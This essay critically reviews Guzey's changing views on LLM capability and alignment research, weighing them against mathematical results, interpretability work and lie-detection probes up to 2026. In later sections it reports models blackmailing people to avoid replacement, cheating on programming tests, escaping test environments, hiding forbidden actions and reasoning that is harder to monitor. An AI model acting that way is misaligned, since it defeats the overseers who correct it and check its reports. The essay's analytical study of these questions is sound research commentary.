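Guzey now blames the 9.11 mistake on missing context. Most of the other failures he had collected in 2024 no longer occurred, and ChatGPT usually got the answer on the first try. He also came to think that reinforcement learning makes LLMs creative, because it rewards whatever works, including solutions no human has thought of. He quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that models trained this way learn strategies such as backtracking and approaching a problem from different angles. Guzey had failed to get similar persistence from ChatGPT in 2023. Getting it took a change in training rather than a better-worded instruction, but the reasoning models are still neural networks.

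Guzey still denies that general intelligence exists. As evidence, he says that he can't multiply 328 by 572 in his head, though he admits he can do more with a piece of paper. He might have been less scornful of chain of thought in 2024 if he had compared it with working out a multiplication on paper.

In the 2025 essay, Guzey says that his earlier apocalyptic belief and the loss of his place at OpenAI had overwhelmed him. He says that for most of 2024 he basically stopped using ChatGPT and paid attention only to news that AI was "not happening". If so, his "zero minutes", the biggest datapoint behind his scepticism, partly reflected his wish to avoid the subject.

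His new evidence also consists of single cases. ChatGPT identified the main point of a short piece he was writing when a very smart friend did not, and he treats this as almost proof that it can generalize beyond its training data. A single success counts for more than a single failure, because it shows that something is possible, while a failure may be due to the wording of the question. But Guzey was the only judge of what his main point was. He was also working for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so anyone who discounted his scepticism because the company had turned him away should also discount his renewed belief.

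### AI and research in 2026

Results in mathematics have since refuted the claim that LLMs are no help with research. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had proposed that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

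By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that if a map is given by polynomials and its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then other polynomials can reverse the map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Nobody had written it down before, so it could not have come from a database.

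Computer scientists have had the same kind of help. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. It uses no randomness and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, relays their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. Going by his 2024 view, Guzey would have expected people to supply the ideas and the model to tidy up the prose.

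AI models have also improved on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The programmer antirez writes that in 2025 almost everybody finally stopped calling LLMs "stochastic parrots", machines with no representation of what a prompt means. Describing LLMs as "verbally fluent databases" was a version of the same idea.

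The results for everyday research are more mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, although Guzey had thought LLMs were good at coding.

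He had also suggested in 2024 that AI might slow science down, as he believes cheap data and computing power had done in economics, where regressions crowded out conceptual work. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in February, the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code gives him a first answer to a research question with almost no effort, where he once had to put something together clumsily or ask a student. He adds that nobody yet knows what this will do to research in the long run. It could speed science up by leaving researchers more time for harder questions, or slow it down by drawing them into too many easy ones.

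A defender of Guzey's earlier view could reply that mathematics is a special case, because a computer or a referee can check a proof, and so developers can reward a model for being right. An anonymous comment under Guzey's 2025 essay makes a similar point about sleep, his best-known subject. The commenter asked ChatGPT about the science of eight hours' sleep, and it kept answering that there was good evidence that shorter sleep harms health. Only after a lot of prompting did it answer that six, seven and eight hours are indistinguishable. The commenter evidently shared Guzey's opinion of the sleep research and was testing a 2025 model, so the exchange proves little by itself. Still, proving a theorem has no direct bearing on whether a model can read a messy literature critically, which is the kind of research the commenter was testing. But if "out-of-distribution" comes to mean whatever the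 models can't yet do, no result could count against Guzey's earlier view.

The Remote Labor Index is better evidence for caution. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, up from 2.5% for the best agent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Fable 5.2 still fell short on most projects, which supports Guzey's sense that LLMs are very uneven, but not his account of where they are weak. He expected them to handle routine work and fail at research, but in 2026 they were solving famous open problems while still failing at many ordinary freelance projects.

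His doubts about serious writing have held up better. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. Sloan (2026), in *The human voice*, urges people to read Alpöge's note because it is "so clearly and beautifully human", and contrasts it with the big AI companies' unsigned, increasingly AI-generated publications, which have a certain "smoothness". This is one writer's taste, but Sloan is not hostile to AI and declared in the same year that AGI had arrived.

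## His arguments about alignment research

Guzey published two essays about alignment in 2023, six months apart. In the first, he urged people to join the field because it was finally becoming a science. In the second, he asked whether the field should pause because its progress was speeding up AI.

### From alchemy to chemistry

Guzey published *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* on 25 April 2023, while he was trying to get into OpenAI. He writes that for years his first reaction to any alignment paper was "oh my god why would you do this". People had worked on the problem for a long time without producing anything he found useful, and he thought the field's leaders were hostile to anyone who challenged their ideas. He argues that machine learning researchers stayed away because there were no solid benchmarks to prove their contributions on. He also writes that some key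 figures were better known for Harry Potter fan fiction than for technical results. This was a dig at Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already writing about dangerous AI in the early 2000s.

Guzey then argues that a field can look like this just before it succeeds. By 1700, alchemy had failed for centuries, yet it was turning into chemistry. In 1903 the New York Times suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew two months later. Neural networks failed for decades because computers were too weak.

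Guzey chose these examples knowing how they had turned out. Astrologers and inventors of perpetual motion machines also persisted through centuries of failure, without ever succeeding. So a long record of failure doesn't prove that alignment is hopeless, but it isn't a sign of a breakthrough either. Guzey partly admits this. Despite his title, he writes that he doesn't know whether alignment is turning into chemistry, and he calls working on it a gamble worth taking because AGI seems close. This is a better argument than the analogy, since it requires only high stakes and a modest chance of success.

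Alchemy is also an awkward example for alignment researchers to follow. As Guzey notes, chemists never achieved the alchemists' big goal of making gold. They succeeded by studying materials for other purposes. If alignment researchers did the same, they would learn many useful things about AI models without learning how to control a superintelligence.

He advises newcomers to "discard history, stop reading the literature, and think for yourself". He says they should set a timer for an hour, write down all their thoughts on alignment, and repeat this daily until they run out. They should read other people's work only after that.

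### Finding out what a model believes

Guzey thought the key problem was how to evaluate AI systems when people don't understand what the systems are doing. He knew of no practical progress on it until Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a language model treats as true without using any correct answers.

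Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts with yes/no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", so one version is true and the other false. They run the model on both versions and record its internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. To remove the effect of the answer word itself, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Then they train a linear probe that turns the activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the statement is true.

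The probe learns by minimizing a loss with two terms:

loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No)]²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term measures confidence and is small only when one of the probabilities is near 0.

| p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
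|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, because nothing in the formula depends on which answer is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one to mislead the models. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the accuracy of CCS on that model. The wrong answers had little effect on most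 of the other models, so the evidence that CCS can separate what a model represents from what it outputs comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

Guzey doubted that this method would solve alignment, but he called it a proof of concept that "unsupervised alignment is indeed possible". That overstates the result, because knowing what a model represents as true would help people check the model but would not give it the right goals. And Burns and colleagues could measure their success only on questions that people can already answer.

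Eight months later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Its loss would be exactly zero if, for example, it gave "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question had an even number of words, and did the reverse whenever the number was odd. The same is true for any other yes/no property of the question.

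The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test this, the researchers randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts containing film reviews. The probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes tracked her opinion instead of the review. This is a serious problem for alignment, because a powerful model will probably represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and these can be as consistent as the truth.

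Others had published similar doubts before Guzey's essay. Farquhar and colleagues cite a December 2022 post suggesting that a model able to play many roles could contain many truth-like features, and a March 2023 post describing several different probes with low loss and high accuracy. Anyone who followed Guzey's advice about the literature would have missed both. Guzey didn't arrive at the paper by thinking alone, either. Aschenbrenner (2023) had praised it a month earlier in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post that Burns helped with, and Guzey thanks Aschenbrenner for making him finally write his essay.

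*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) helps explain why CCS works. Schouten and Bloem removed each term of the loss in turn and found that the confidence term matters more. This term pulls the probe towards whatever varies most in the activations, which is often truth if the paired statements differ in little else. Accuracy was 99% on simple statements about cities but only 54% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

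Burns also helped develop a more successful method that needs no human labels, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). It searches for a set of true/false labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones in tests of mathematics and common misconceptions. The method failed to recover the researchers' undisclosed preference for poems that mention the sun, since nothing would lead the model to judge poems that way. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found no method of this kind reliable on harder data. When the task was to judge the accuracy of politicians' statements, for example, most methods picked up political leaning instead.

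Probes trained on labelled lies have done better, though the results conflict. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had difficulty finding models that really believe the opposite of what they say, so they trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief, such as that the user is female, and to deny it. Detectors that scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on these, where 0.50 is chance. Four months later, in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results with 163,016 labelled transcripts and larger probes. Their probe distinguished lies from honest denials almost perfectly when two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal and only one was lying.

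Guzey was therefore right to expect a lot from looking inside models, but the best lie detectors now use the labels that Burns and colleagues hoped to do without. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty of labelling by training mostly on lies that are evident from the transcript itself, so the labeller doesn't need to know more than the model. But most of their training data is artificial, and no one can yet test such a probe on a superintelligence that is trying to hide something.

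### Measuring alignment

In his October essay, Guzey complains that AI has benchmarks for capabilities and for ordinary safety but none for alignment. He also objects that people's estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI will destroy or permanently subjugate humanity, range from 0.1% to 99.9% with no rigorous model behind any of them. He points out that when physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they calculated whether it could.

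The physicists had a tested theory of the reactions involved, and nobody has one for superintelligence. But Guzey's complaint about the numbers still holds. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Without a tested theory, low estimates are no more reliable than high ones, so the lack of one doesn't support the essay's suggestion that people can relax.

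Alignment now has a rough measure. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the company uses one AI model to audit another. The auditor puts the model in a situation such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, then tries to make it misbehave. A third model judges the result. Leike calls this "very imperfect" but the best measure available. Its main weakness is that it works only if the judge can recognize bad behaviour.

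### Paperclips and ChatGPT

Guzey begins his case that alignment was going well by contrasting ChatGPT with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity in order to make as many paperclips as possible. In his account, the maximizer pursues its goal ruthlessly, runs until it has finished, and has no grasp of what people actually want. He argues that ChatGPT has no real goals and only play-acts when someone gives it one, that it stops and asks what to do next, and that it understands what people want so well that they ask it to improve their prompts.

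The last contrast is hard to reconcile with his account of that summer, when he concluded that LLMs didn't understand what people were asking them to do. All three also address a version of the danger that Aschenbrenner had already set aside in the post Guzey recommended in April. Aschenbrenner thought the paperclip story was outdated because developers can't give an AI a precise goal. They select whatever performs well in training without knowing what it has learned to pursue, a problem CoinRun also illustrates.

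The first two contrasts no longer hold for today's agents. They work for long periods without asking for directions, and some have pursued goals in ways their developers did not want. Hollinsworth and colleagues list recent incidents in which agents escaped from their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

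The third contrast has held up, but it is less reassuring than Guzey thought, because an AI can understand what people want and still do something else. The agents in these incidents seemed to know that their overseers would object.

### Superposition

Guzey also lists research from the previous year that impressed him, including training models on feedback from other AI models and using GPT-4 to explain the inner workings of GPT-2. He infers that better models make alignment research easier. Leike's experience supports this inference, since by early 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. A reader commenting on Leike's post reasonably objects that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they can't correct each other as independent scientists do.

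The list also included a method that provably erases a concept from a network's activations, provided the network encodes it linearly. That condition matters because the network may store the same information in another form. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge seem only to hide it. They studied other methods, so their finding doesn't contradict the proof, but it is a reason not to expect too much from the erasure method.

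Guzey was most excited about Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which came out as he was finishing the essay. He wrote that Anthropic seemed to have "literally solved" superposition, the problem that one neuron may represent several concepts, which makes a network hard to interpret. Anthropic trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. Guzey also quoted the researcher Nina Rimsky, who thought the paper changed little because the technique was already known.

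By 2026 some researchers doubted that the neurons had been so tangled in the first place. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a model as the features from an autoencoder. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel's author, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

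If they are right, networks are easier to understand than people feared in 2023. That would support Guzey's optimism but not his reason for it, since researchers may not have needed the second network. Anthropic's method also did not soon lead to a full understanding of any large model. Lindsey writes that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from that long-term goal, towards monitoring models and investigating their misbehaviour.

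### Whether alignment work speeds up AI

Guzey then uses the October essay's optimism as an argument against alignment research. Before further training, language models ramble and ignore instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, made them usable by hundreds of millions of people. Alignment researchers worried about extinction developed RLHF, so in Guzey's view they started the AI race themselves. If poor alignment is also what keeps AI from working autonomously, fixing it could cause a fast takeoff, and he asks whether it is time to pause alignment research.

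Paul Christiano, who had led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, had answered much of this nine months earlier in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argues that imitating good examples works nearly as well and that other developers would eventually have adopted RLHF. In his view, holding it back would have hidden how capable the models were, making progress later but more abrupt. He also thinks that researchers need to build the simple method before they can study how it fails and test better ones. In a footnote, he guesses that his work brought powerful AI forward by a few days. One critic in the comments thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

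Neither side can measure what would have happened without alignment researchers' work on RLHF, and Christiano was judging his own work. But Guzey shows only that the product that started the boom used RLHF. He doesn't show that the boom depended on alignment researchers, and companies had strong commercial reasons of their own to make models follow instructions. RLHF may well have brought wide use forward, perhaps by months, without much changing how capable AI would eventually become.

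His proposal to pause alignment research also doesn't distinguish between making a chatbot helpful and finding out whether a model is lying about its goals. The first increases sales much more than the second, so companies would continue it under another name, and a pause would mainly stop the second. Guzey had drawn this distinction himself in April, when he wrote that RLHF "won't cut it for AGI". By October he thought RLHF was working better as models got smarter, even though he had spent part of the year studying jailbreaks, which are ways of getting models to ignore their safety training.

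### Where alignment stands in 2026

In early 2026, Leike thought alignment was unsolved but looked increasingly solvable. He had been nervous in 2025, when models trained heavily by reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests, lied and, in experiments, blackmailed people to avoid replacement. Fairly simple additions to the training data then worked well, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on, such blackmail fell to almost nothing in Anthropic's tests. Some of what the field once feared has also proved easier. According to Transformer, researchers in 2019 were still debating how an AI could learn human values, but LLMs turned out to learn a good deal about them from human writing.

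But Leike also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models do. He says the hard problem is aligning models that people can no longer follow, and he plans to build a trustworthy AI researcher that can solve it. Those easy conditions have since begun to disappear. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Leike also wrote before the incidents that Hollinsworth and colleagues describe. His evidence supports Guzey's claim that alignment is more tractable than people once thought, but not the suggestion that alignment research could safely pause.

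### AGI as a meme

Guzey says he already had a more sweeping reason to stop worrying. He saw AGI as a meme, an idea that spreads because it grips people. In his retrospective, he compares this meme to the rise of monotheism, calls Yudkowsky "a classic doom cult founder" and says that every doom cult of the last 2,000 years was wrong. As evidence, he quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 hope that the Singularity meme would "infect a majority of all receptive individuals".

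The quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky was then promoting a Singularity that he hoped for and only later came to fear. Guzey's own appendix includes a passage by the writer Jon Evans, who says that the teenage Yudkowsky couldn't wait for the Singularity and was sure superintelligent machines would be more ethical than people.

Why people hold a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. People might accept the danger of AI because it is frightening and gives their lives meaning, and AI might still be dangerous. Guzey's theory can show that the number of believers is poor evidence, if they would believe in the danger whether or not it was real. Somebody would still have to answer the arguments that convinced some of them. Scepticism can be attractive too. In his April essay, Guzey had quoted the writer Gwern on a 1940 magazine article that told readers not to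 lose sleep over the atomic bomb, five years before it existed.

The record of failed prophecies justifies suspicion of anyone who names a date. It is weaker evidence about whether extinction will happen, because nobody would be left to look back on a prediction of extinction that came true.

Guzey praises two essays that might make a better case for calm, Tyler Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* and Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang's *Why transformative AI is really, really hard to achieve*. But he repeats none of their reasons, so his praise adds no argument. Ramani and Wang's title at least addresses the right question. How hard transformative AI is to achieve depends on technology and the economy, so we can use evidence to judge it in a way that we can't use the psychology of believers.

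Guzey reprints an argument by Kevin Lacker, who compares superintelligence to corporations and governments. Nike is far more powerful than any individual and puts profit above human values, yet people live with it because it has to follow rules. Lacker suggests proving that an AI will always obey certain rules instead of trying to give it the right goals, though he admits that such proofs are more or less beyond current abilities. The comparison also leaves out that Nike can act only through its employees, who can refuse, resign or go to the police, while a superintelligence might not need employees.
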